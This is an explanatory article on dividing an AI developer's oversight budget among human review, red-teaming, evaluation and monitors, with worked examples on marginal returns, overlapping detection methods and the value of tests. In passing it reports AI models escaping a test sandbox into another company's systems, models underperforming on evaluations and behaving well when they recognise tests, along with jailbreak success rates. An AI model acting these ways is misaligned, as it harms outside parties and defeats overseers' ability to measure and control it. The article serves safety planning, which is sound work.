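# How to Divide an AI Oversight Budget Between Human Review, Red-Teaming and Evaluation

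## What an oversight budget buys

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer's *oversight budget* is the expert hours, computing power and calendar time it can use to find and stop harmful behaviour in its models. Some of the harm comes from users, such as someone who wants a model's help to break into a computer network, and some comes from the model's own errors, such as an unsafe medical prescription. The developer divides the budget among three methods: people can check what the model does (human review), people or machines can try to make it fail (red-teaming), and the developer can run it through a set of tests (evaluation). Automated monitors do some of the checking and draw on the same budget. No developer can check every output, try every attack and run every test, so each has to decide where additional time or computing power would do the most good.

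### The methods and what they use up

*Human review* means people checking a model's outputs or actions, before or after they take effect. A small and unusually clear example is the pilot Utah approved in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot runs for twelve months under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), and the state's regulatory relief covers only the service described in the company's proposal and safety protocol.

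*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or machines, for inputs or situations that make a model fail. Anthropic opened its model Claude Fable 5 to a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on every kind of request, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only for a particular task.

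*Evaluation* means running a model on a set of tests to estimate what it can do or how often it misbehaves. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on skills such as exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above an earlier preview of Mythos.

A *monitor* is an automated system that scores a model's outputs or actions for signs of harm. Fable 5 uses classifiers as monitors to detect cybersecurity work and switch the user to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

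Each method uses a different scarce resource. Human review takes reviewer hours, and the hours needed grow in proportion to the model's use. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a mathematical treatment of review capacity, considers a system that is right 55% of the time, with reviewers who catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check. They must check about 85% of all outputs for 80% of the delivered outputs to be correct.

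Red-teaming takes the time of the fairly few specialists who know how to attack a model or can tell whether its answer about a pathogen is dangerous. Monitors mainly need computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Evaluation also needs computing power, but it is often limited most by the number of days between a model's completion and its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentioned reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led that work at the company, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

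These resources are only partly interchangeable. Money buys more processors, within limits, but it can't produce an experienced virologist at short notice, and ten virologists can't finish a week-long test in a day. Automation lets computing power replace some specialist hours, though the substitution is inexact. Anthropic's automated red-teaming ran attacks of 400 turns and could rewind whenever the model blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. But Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use, sometimes no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Automated attempts and expert hours therefore can't be counted in the same units. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, sets a goal of internal red-teaming that finds more potential jailbreaks than all its bug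 bounty participants combined. Meeting that goal would make the company less dependent on outsiders' time.

Days are the hardest resource to get in exchange for others, because a developer can add them only by going slower. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to harden and red-team its research systems.

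### Preventing harm and learning about it

The benefit of human review can shift from mostly direct to mostly informational as the number of patients grows. If a physician in Utah refuses a prescription for the 40th patient, the review prevents harm directly because that patient never takes the drug. For the 300th patient, the physician reviews a decision that has already taken effect and can at best correct it late. By the 600th, most patients fall outside the weekly sample, so they benefit only if the physician finds a fault in someone else's prescription and the company then repairs the system.

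Fable 5's classifiers also reduce risk directly, because they act while the user is still asking. Red-teaming and evaluation rarely do. For example, the bug bounty participants' discovery of two jailbreaks did not by itself make anyone safer. Risk falls when a developer fixes the vulnerability or changes its decision about a release.

OpenAI's unreleased model Astra shows how test results can lead to action. Internal tests on 7 August 2026 gave such strong results that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had already tied decisions to these levels. The company does not deploy a model at the "high" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists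 the Astra evidence as one of two developments behind the company's concern. The pause and the hardening followed. The tests did not reduce the risk by themselves, and acting on them took two weeks.

The other development was an accident in July, when OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face. Testing can therefore cause direct harm, and anyone estimating its benefit fairly has to subtract that harm.

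Information also has to reach someone who will use it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described an internal safety group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the leadership on deployment. The leadership can reject the advice. A test's value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out because someone ran the test first. If the leadership would release the model whatever the tests showed, and nobody would repair anything either, that value is zero, however well designed the tests are. Companies usually have more options than releasing or withholding a model, so a test result can also matter by changing the form of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explained that the company released one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general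 use.

### The next unit and the average unit

A developer needs a common measure to compare methods, and the usual choice is *expected harm*, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains after the developer's efforts. Anthropic uses the idea similarly when it promises to analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". *Marginal risk reduction* is the fall in expected harm from one more unit of effort on one method, with everything else unchanged. A method has *diminishing returns* when each further unit removes less risk than the one before.

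The figures below are invented. They describe a developer that starts with 100 points of expected harm and spends up to four units of its budget (for example, four weeks of a specialist team's time) on red-teaming and fixing the problems the team finds.

| Units of red-teaming | Total harm averted | Averted by this unit | Average per unit | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
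| 2 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 23.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 75 | 5 | 18.8 | 25 |

Suppose the developer has spent three units on red-teaming and has one left, and that a first unit of human review would now avert another 12 points. Spending the last unit on review would bring the total to 82 points averted, compared with 75 if it went to more red-teaming. A manager who went by average results would choose red-teaming, which has averted 23.3 points per unit, almost twice what review offers. That average is misleading because it includes the 40 points from the first week, which another week of red-teaming would not repeat. Splitting a whole budget takes a fuller rule, because each method changes what is left for the others to catch, but that rule starts from the same column of differences.

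Real averages can be misread in the same way. Testers in the Fable 5 bug bounty found two jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours, an average of about 500 hours each. That average alone doesn't show whether another 500 hours would turn up a third. They may have found both in the first 10 hours and nothing in the next 990, or they may have found the second near the end, using a line of attack they had only begun to explore.

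Diminishing returns are an assumption, though a reasonable one. Azevedo built them into his model by making cost rise with the square of effort, so doubling the review effort at one point costs four times as much. He defended this as standard practice in resource allocation theory, not with measurements. Actual returns can be more uneven. A red team may spend its first unit building tools and avert nothing, and an evaluation may make no difference until one more result changes a release decision.

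### The other meaning of "marginal"

AI companies' safety policies use "marginal risk" in a different sense, to mean the risk that a model adds relative to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible baselines, including human performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines by whether they include modern AI systems, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise contrasts fixed historical standards with assessments of the additional risk from a model.

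Competitors' models are the contentious baseline. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six developers referred to it explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for example, let it lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so that clause may not last. Anthropic's current policy still allows this type of argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the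 risk report.

A model can have almost no marginal risk in this sense even when another unit of oversight would be very valuable. For example, if a rival has already released a model that gives equally bad medical advice, a developer's model adds little risk by this measure. Another unit of review could still protect many of its users from harm because, as Williams and colleagues pointed out, accidental harm is likely to grow with the number of people exposed.

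An attacker turned away by one company may use a rival's model instead, in which case the safeguard prevents less harm than the company would estimate from its own logs. Williams and colleagues doubted that this happens as reliably as the policies imply. Attackers may not know about the riskier model, may find it awkward to switch, or may get more from using two models together than from either alone.

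### Why real figures are hard to get

A developer would struggle to fill in the table with its own numbers. The worst harms are rare, and Williams and colleagues noted that they also depend heavily on context and leave little empirical evidence. If a harm occurs once in a million uses, ten thousand realistic tests will most likely produce no cases of it, whether or not an improvement has halved the rate. Developers therefore count more frequent events, such as jailbreaks found or tests failed, but converting those counts into expected harm takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic also notes in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

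Overlap between methods also makes the figures misleading. Suppose a monitor stops 70 of every 100 harmful actions, and reviewers working alone would stop 60. Adding the reviewers stops another 18 of the remaining 30 if their misses are independent of the monitor's, but may stop none if they miss the same cases. The separate success rates are the same in both situations, so testing each method by itself can't distinguish them. Similarly, in Azevedo's model, errors are correlated when two parts of a workflow depend on one source, and quality at the point where the parts join drops by 29% when that source fails.

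Prevented harm is also hard to measure. When a prescription is refused, there is a record of the refusal but not of the reaction the drug would have caused. An attacker who gives up leaves even less evidence. A developer could estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents by withholding it from some users and comparing outcomes, but this is hard to defend for the harms that matter most. These difficulties may help explain why Williams and colleagues judged in 2025 that companies appeared to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own mitigations.

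Successful review can make the model look better than it is, an effect Azevedo calls masking. In his example, a system gets 66.7% of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so the delivered output is 90% correct. Anyone who judges the system by that output will think it about 35% more competent than it is, and may well decide that it needs less review. Azevedo recommends scoring the output before anyone corrects it and basing decisions about trust on that score. A developer that does this knows how many errors its reviewers catch, but still has to guess how much damage each error would have done.

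## Dividing a fixed budget between methods that overlap

A developer can divide a whole budget by repeating the comparison between one more unit of red-teaming and a first unit of review. Suppose that, at the current split, the last unit of red-teaming averts 0.5 points of expected harm and another unit of review would avert 2. Moving one unit from red-teaming to review then averts about 1.5 more points. Each further move gains less, because each added unit of review averts less harm than the one before, while each unit taken from red-teaming was averting more. When no move gains anything, the developer has found the best split, and the last unit spent on every funded method averts the same amount of harm.

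Some methods may get nothing, because even their first unit would avert less risk than the last unit spent elsewhere. Where units differ in price, the developer should equalise marginal risk reduction per unit of cost across the methods it funds. If a week of expert red-teaming averts 3 points of risk but costs three times as much as a week of review that averts 1, the two are equally good purchases.

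The standard derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on the budget. Write R for residual risk and xᵢ for the spending on method i. At the best split,

−∂R/∂xᵢ = λ for every method that gets money, and

−∂R/∂xᵢ ≤ λ for every method that gets none.

The left-hand side is the marginal risk reduction of method i. The multiplier λ is the harm that one more unit of total budget would avert, and its value has to make the spending add up to the budget. (It also bears on whether the budget is large enough, which is a separate question.)

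Reviewer hours, processors and days are separate budgets. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* extends the technique to any finite number of limits at once. Each scarce resource then has its own value per unit, equal to the extra harm that one more unit would avert. A method deserves more effort as long as the extra effort averts at least as much harm as the total value of the resources it uses. If a developer has idle processors, an extra one has a value of zero.

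### Three separate harms

The arithmetic is easiest when the methods don't overlap because each addresses a different harm. In this invented example, review addresses a harm with an expected loss of 40 points, red-teaming one of 30 and evaluation one of 20. The developer acts on everything the methods find. Applying x units of effort to a method reduces the expected loss from its harm from L to L exp(−kx). The rate k is 0.05 for review and evaluation and 0.10 for red-teaming, so each unit of effort removes about 5% of the remaining loss for review or evaluation and about 10% for red-teaming.

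The marginal risk reduction is kL exp(−kx). It starts at 3 points per unit for red-teaming, 2 for review and 1 for evaluation. Setting it equal to λ and solving for x gives the spending on each funded method:

x = (1/k) ln(kL/λ)

| Budget | Review | Red-teaming | Evaluation | Residual risk | Averted by the next unit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 80.1 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 69.2 | 1.64 |
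| 24.8 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 27.9 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 24.8 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 51.9 | 30.0 | 38.1 | 7.5 | 0.15 |

The first four units all go to red-teaming. Review gets funding once the return on red-teaming has fallen to 2 points, and evaluation gets funding once the budget reaches about 24.8 units, when the returns on the other two methods have fallen to 1 point. Although red-teaming is funded first, it has the smallest share by 120 units, because it works quickly and soon has little left to remove.

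With a budget of 60 units, the best split leaves 24.8 of the original 90 points of harm, and an equal split of 20 units per method leaves 26.1. Giving everything to red-teaming, the method whose first unit reduces harm the most, leaves 60.1, nearly all of it harm that red-teaming can't reduce.

The formula needs a correction when the budget is small. With 10 units to divide among all three methods, it would assign evaluation −5.9 units, so the developer has to drop evaluation and divide the 10 units between the other two. In *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development*, Huang and Lyu (2005) made the same correction when dividing testing time among a program's modules. They too assumed that faults decline exponentially with effort. In one of their examples, the best division of 50,000 hours among ten modules cut the expected number of faults from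 514 to 172.

The exponential curve was used earlier in naval search theory, where it gives the chance of detecting a target after a vessel or aircraft has covered an area along random paths. In *An Introduction to Search Theory*, Braga (1974) described a searcher with two hours to find a target hidden in one of four equal areas, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing the time evenly finds the target 39% of the time, and spending it all in the most likely area finds it 35% of the time. The best plan leaves out the least likely area and finds the target 46% of the time.

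That plan begins in the most likely area and stays there until failure has made the second area equally likely. The searcher then divides the time between those two until the third catches up. The searcher can stop early and still have used the time as well as possible, or carry on if given an extra hour. Likewise, a developer in the three-harm example doesn't need to know its total budget in advance, because putting each new unit where it averts the most harm gives the best split at every budget level.

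Not every search follows an exponential curve. De Guenin (1961) thought the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw "definite drawbacks in others". *Optimum Distribution of Effort* therefore derives a general condition for the best allocation that doesn't depend on it.

### How exact the split has to be

Small mistakes in the split add little risk. In the 60-unit example, moving 5 units from review to evaluation raises residual risk from 24.8 points to 25.4. Moving 10 units raises it to 27.3, so doubling the mistake roughly quadruples the added risk. Small moves add little because the methods have equal marginal returns at the best split, so the gain from giving one method a few more units almost offsets the loss from taking them from another.

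Mistakes about the harms also add fairly little residual risk. A developer that believed the evaluation harm was 30 points instead of 20 would spend 18.9 units on evaluation instead of 14.1 and end with 25.2 points of residual risk. The best spending on a method depends on the logarithm of the harm, which reduces the effect of errors. Huang and Lyu saw the same effect when they raised the estimated number of faults in one module by 40%. The module's best allocation rose by only 12%, from 6,254 to 7,011 hours.

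This tolerance applies to the split, not to the developer's estimate of its remaining risk. Suppose every method works half as well as the developer believes. Its 60-unit plan then leaves 46.2 points instead of the expected 24.8. The best plan for the true rates would have left 45.1, so the developer's split is close to the best available even though it underestimated its remaining risk by nearly half. The tolerance also doesn't extend to large omissions, since red-teaming alone leaves 60.1 points.

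Rough estimates may be good enough for a developer choosing between methods, because it gains more from finding a worthwhile method it has left out than from refining the budget shares of the methods it already uses.

### The same rule inside a review budget

Reviewers face a similar choice when they decide which cases to look at. Azevedo derives a related rule from what he calls the minimum sufficient oversight principle, which is to minimise the total burden of oversight while requiring a certain amount of correct output. At the solution, obtaining one more correct output adds the same burden for every type of task, unless a type has reached the limit on how much the system may handle.

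If σ is the share of a task type that the system gets right before any correction, Azevedo's allocation is proportional to σ√(σ(1−σ)), which peaks at σ = 0.75. A task type the system gets right 95% of the time receives about 64% of the peak amount, and one it gets right 30% of the time receives about 42%. Azevedo's explanation is that reviewers rarely find errors in very reliable work, while very unreliable work mostly needs redoing.

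This curve shows how much work to give the system under oversight, not how to schedule reviewers, so a small allocation for a weak task type means giving the system less of that work. The curve's exact shape also depends on the quadratic cost that Azevedo assumed. With a linear cost, he notes, the problem becomes more like a knapsack problem, where the best choices are included and the others are left out. He tested the theory on simulations built from its own assumptions and did not compare it with strong alternatives. His much simpler practical advice is to send scarce review to the point in a workflow where it would bring the largest estimated gain, even if quality is lower somewhere else.

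*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual outputs of language models. A reviewer's priorities should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether intervening would help, how much the error matters and what the check costs. In a test on public data, when the budget covered 20% of cases, ranking answers by risk alone did almost as well as ranking by review value on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. On a second measure, ranking by review value left less exposure at every budget tested. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on, so the result illustrates the argument more than it confirms it.

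### When methods catch the same failures

In practice, more than one method can usually detect a given harm. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows how this overlap changes the value of adding a second method. The paper is about faults in conventional software, but the mathematics needs only a list of possible faults and the chance that each method misses each one.

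The *difficulty function* of method A, θ_A(i), is the probability that one application of A fails to find fault i. Its average over all faults is the share that A misses.

Suppose half of all faults are easy for method A to find and half are hard. It misses an easy fault with probability 0.2 and a hard one with probability 0.8, so one application misses half of all faults on average. Out of 100 faults, the first application leaves 10 easy and 40 hard ones, and a second leaves 2 and 32. Together they miss 34% of faults, compared with the 25% (0.5 × 0.5) they would miss if the second application were independent of the first.

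The two applications are independent for any particular fault. Dependence appears only because the faults differ. A fault that has survived one application is probably of the hard type, so it will probably survive another. In symbols, with E for the average over faults,

E(θ_A²) = (E θ_A)² + Var(θ_A)

The first term on the right is the 25% expected under independence. The variance adds a penalty of 9 percentage points here, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard for A to detect. Repeating a method therefore does worse than expected under independence in every realistic case.

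In the exponential curve from the three-harm example, each unit removes the same fraction of what remains. But method A's first unit removes 50% of the faults, its second removes 32% of the remainder and its third removes 24% of what is then left, because the easy faults run out. A developer that assumes a method's early success rate will continue will expect too much from the later units.

Now let method B be the mirror image of A, missing the first type with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On its own, B is exactly as good as A. Applied after A, it leaves 8 of the 10 easy-for-A faults and 8 of the 40 hard ones, so the pair misses only 16%. For two different methods, the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

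E(θ_A θ_B) = (E θ_A)(E θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

When each method tends to find the faults the other misses, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer faults than it would if the methods were independent. The pair misses more when the covariance is positive, because both methods tend to miss the same faults.

A weaker method can be the better second choice. Suppose method C misses the two types of fault with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. On its own it misses 60% of faults, compared with 50% for A, so a ranking based on separate scores would put C last. But after one application of A, using C reduces the share missed to 21%, while using A again reduces it only to 34%.

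Littlewood and colleagues proved more generally that if applying method A twice would leave the same failure rate as applying method B twice, then applying each once always leaves a lower rate, provided the two methods aren't identical. With several methods, under suitable assumptions that they are equally effective, the best plan spreads the applications as evenly as possible. For example, five applications of three methods should be split two, two and one.

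Equal merit is a hard condition to meet, and diversity doesn't make up for every weakness. If A misses two equally common types of fault with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and B misses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the covariance is negative. Yet using A twice misses 2.5% of faults, while using one of each misses 12.5%.

The equal-marginal-return rule still applies when methods overlap, as long as returns keep diminishing, but each return has to be calculated differently. The value of another unit of red-teaming is the total harm it would remove across all types of failure. For each type, that is the remaining harm multiplied by the fraction that the extra unit would remove. Money spent on review reduces some of the remaining harm, so it also reduces the return on red-teaming. A developer therefore can't find the best split by working out a separate return curve for each method.

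### What the railway-signalling data showed

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment psychologists had run earlier for another purpose. The psychologists recruited 88 computer science students and taught them the basics of railway signalling. Half then learned to check programs by reading the code, and the other half to test programs by running them. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight faults of kinds the researchers had seen at real contractors. After some exclusions, the data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

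Each group usually found some faults that the other usually missed. In the second program, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these miss rates to calculate what various combinations would miss.

| Method | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking once | 41.2% | 44.0% |
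| Testing once | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, using each method once works better than using either method twice, even though checking is the better method on its own. In the first program, the covariance is slightly positive, so the pair does slightly worse than independence predicts, but mixing is still better because repeating a method brings a larger penalty. In the second, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than independence predicts.

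The figures are more precise than the evidence supports. There were only sixteen faults, the participants were students, and no program was checked and then tested. The figures for pairs come from multiplying individual miss rates, which assumes that two people working separately miss any given fault independently.

Developers usually want to predict how methods will combine on a new system, whose faults they haven't seen. Littlewood and colleagues suggested grouping faults into classes. In the railway data, one class involved labels for train routes over sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of those faults and 33% of the rest, while testers missed 29% and 55%, respectively. Using these four rates, one would predict that a checker and a tester together would miss 18.8% of all sixteen faults, close to the 18.9% from the full data. A developer could estimate such rates on past systems and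 adjust the mix of classes for a new one.

The fault classes are less reliable for judging the benefit of repeating a method. Littlewood and colleagues imagined a program in which half the faults were of the route type, and calculated that testing twice would miss 19.2% of faults, slightly fewer than the 19.4% missed by using each method once. But that calculation treats all the faults in a class as equally difficult, which overstates the benefit of repetition, as they acknowledged for such estimates in general. If the sixteen individual faults are given the same half-and-half weighting, testing twice misses about 23% and using each method once still misses about 19%, so the apparent exception disappears.

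The closest counterpart for AI relies on argument rather than measured miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models safe, mostly through training, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The cheap techniques related to current practice, such as training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, seemed to complement representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

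Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways. Their reasoning matches the case of method C, though they describe their judgements as highly exploratory. They left out evaluation and monitoring, where the same question arises. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, evaluation and red-teaming may both miss the problem, and a developer gains little by moving money between them. Review of the model's ordinary use has a better chance of catching it.

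### Faults found and failures prevented

Judging methods by how many flaws they find can favor the less useful method. Suppose a model has ten flaws. Nine of them each cause one failure per million uses, and the tenth causes one per thousand. If one method finds the nine rare flaws and the developer repairs them, failures fall from 1,009 per million uses to 1,000. If another method finds only the tenth and the developer repairs it, failures fall to 9 per million.

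Littlewood and colleagues judged methods separately by faults found, weighting each fault by how likely it is to be present, and by reliability, weighting each fault by how often it makes the program fail. The results about repetition and diversity hold under both weightings, but the numbers can differ a great deal. Two methods that find the same number of faults may reduce the failure rate by different amounts, and a pair that complements itself well on one measure may overlap on the other.

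Software testers have long disagreed about *operational testing*. It runs a program on inputs drawn at random from its real pattern of use, so the chance of finding a fault is proportional to how often that fault would cause trouble. Critics say the method wastes effort because it ignores what the designers know about where faults are likely to be. An evaluation on a random sample of ordinary requests resembles operational testing, while red-teaming is closer to the directed search the critics prefer.

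Failures should also be weighted by expected harm, because they differ in severity. A flaw that appears once in ten million uses but helps someone make a dangerous pathogen could outweigh all ten of the flaws above, and a random sample of ordinary use would almost certainly miss it. Sampling is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms, and directed search to rare, severe ones. The number of problems each method finds is a poor measure of its value.

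### Where the rule breaks

The rule depends on returns diminishing from the first unit, which they don't do when a method has set-up costs. In *Software Quality Economics for Combining Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner drew the typical return on a testing method as a curve. It starts below zero because of the set-up cost, rises steeply, levels off, and finally falls when testers are still being paid but find nothing new. He based this shape on intuition and earlier work on software testing, and had no real cost data to fit it to.

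A set-up cost can make the marginal comparison misleading. Suppose that, in the example with three separate harms, red-teaming needs 5 units of preparation before it has any effect. Its first unit then averts nothing, so a developer that looked only at the next unit would never fund it. With a total budget of 10 units, skipping red-teaming happens to be right. Spending everything on review leaves 74.3 points of residual risk, while paying for the preparation and dividing the other 5 units leaves 78.1. With 60 units, skipping it is a large mistake, because a plan without red-teaming leaves 42.6 points and a plan with it leaves 27.4. The developer therefore has to compare whole plans with and without red-teaming, applying the marginal rule within each.

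Wagner also illustrated combining methods by using one until its net benefit peaks and then starting another. With a fixed budget, that is usually too late, because at the peak the last unit of the first method only just pays for itself, and the second may have offered a better return for some time. Wagner did account for overlap. In his example, which uses invented costs, testing saves 5,000 on its own but only about 2,300 after code checking.

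Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose evaluation removes all 20 points of its harm once the developer has spent 20 units on a complete set of tests, but removes none before then. The tests are worth buying only when λ is below 1, so as λ falls past 1, the best total spending jumps from 24.8 units to 44.8. No value of λ corresponds to a budget of 35. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the multiplier technique "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but it may not find one. With 35 units, the developer has to work out the best plan without the tests, which leaves 41.4 points of residual risk, and the best plan with them, which leaves 41.7.

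Adding more human review can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and starts approving requests without much thought. In this model, a system that sends 500 actions a day for approval can be less safe than one that sends five.

The last difficulty is that some methods depend on each other, as red-teaming and repair do. Littlewood and colleagues assumed that every detected fault gets removed, and Huang and Lyu assumed that this happens immediately and introduces no new faults. Wagner did include the cost of repairs, and noted that they cost more after a test than after an inspection because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not where.

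Suppose a red team finds ten flaws a week and the engineers can repair four. Another red-teamer would add to the backlog and avert almost no harm, except perhaps by finding a flaw serious enough to be repaired before the others. Another engineer would reduce risk immediately. If the developer has neither red-teamers nor engineers, the first unit of each averts no harm without the other, so the marginal rule would never fund either. The developer should therefore treat finding and fixing as one method and count their combined effort. If finding a typical flaw takes one unit of effort and repairing it takes two, the developer should compare the harm averted by a repaired flaw with the harm three units would avert elsewhere.

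## When a test is worth its cost

A test result averts harm only if someone acts on it, and decision theorists have worked out how to value information on that basis. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the general method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied it to a construction company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and no company can see the others' bids. A company that learned the lowest rival bid could bid just below it, or stay out if its own costs were higher. The information is worth the company's expected profit with it minus its expected profit without it.

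When the information settles the question completely, this difference is the *expected value of perfect information*. Write U(a, s) for the value of taking action a when the truth is s, and E for the average over what the truth might be:

value of perfect information = E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]

The maximum is over actions. The decision-maker chooses after learning the truth in the first term and before learning it in the second.

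Real tests give imperfect evidence, and the *expected value of sample information* measures what that evidence is worth. To calculate it, the decision-maker works out how likely each state of the world would be after each possible result, and which action would then be best. They average the value of those actions over the possible results and subtract the value of deciding now. According to *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, the expected value of sample information is zero if every result would lead to the same decision, and it can never exceed the value of perfect information.

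### Pricing a single test

Suppose releasing a model gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 90 if it is not, while holding it back gains nothing. The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it untested is worth, on average, 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.0 points. A developer that knew the truth would release only a safe model, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points on average. Perfect information therefore adds 4.5 points, so no test can be worth more than that here.

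Now take a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It flags 13.5% of models, and about 30% of those are unsafe. Release breaks even when the chance of "unsafe" is 10%, so the developer should hold back a flagged model. After a clean result the chance is about 1.2%, and the developer should release. The test is worth

0.05 × 0.80 × 90 − 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 = 3.60 − 0.95 = 2.65 points.

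The first term is the harm averted and the second is the benefit lost by holding back safe models.

If the loss is 20 points instead of 90, releasing the model breaks even when it has a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, so it is still worth releasing. The test result no longer changes the decision, so the test is worth nothing, although perfect information would still be worth 1 point. Uncertainty about something important is therefore not enough to justify a particular test.

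The test's value also depends on how likely the developer thinks the model is to be unsafe before testing it. With the loss back at 90, the test has value only if that prior probability is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, the developer would release the model even if the test flagged it, and above it, the developer would hold the model back even if the test found no problem. The value peaks at 6.3 points when the prior is 10%, where the developer would be undecided without the test.

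These calculations depend on the test's error rates, which are hard to establish. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, judged that most evaluations give limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative and are usually recognisable as tests. Simulating deployment instead gave informative estimates of later misbehaviour rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models in experiments have underperformed during evaluations, which would lower the catch rate for some of the models that matter most. If the test in the example catches only 40% of unsafe models, its value falls from 2.65 points to 0.85. If it catches fewer than about 21%, it has no value, and a developer that kept acting on its results would do worse than one that never tested.

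### Running the test again

A second run of the same test adds only about 0.14 points, even if its errors are independent of the first run's. If only one run flags the model, the chance that the model is unsafe is 8.6%, just under the break-even point, so the developer releases it. The developer withholds the model only if both runs flag it.

| Runs | Hold back after | Total value | Added by this run |
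|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 flag | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 2 flags | 2.79 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2 or more flags | 3.77 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2 or more flags | 3.88 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3 or more flags | 4.16 | 0.28 |

Each run after the first adds much less value, but the third adds more than the second because it can break a tie. A developer that stopped after seeing how little the second run added would miss the third run's larger benefit, so it has to compare whole testing plans, as it does with methods that have set-up costs.

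Independence is also a generous assumption, because repeated runs of one test tend to miss the same failures.

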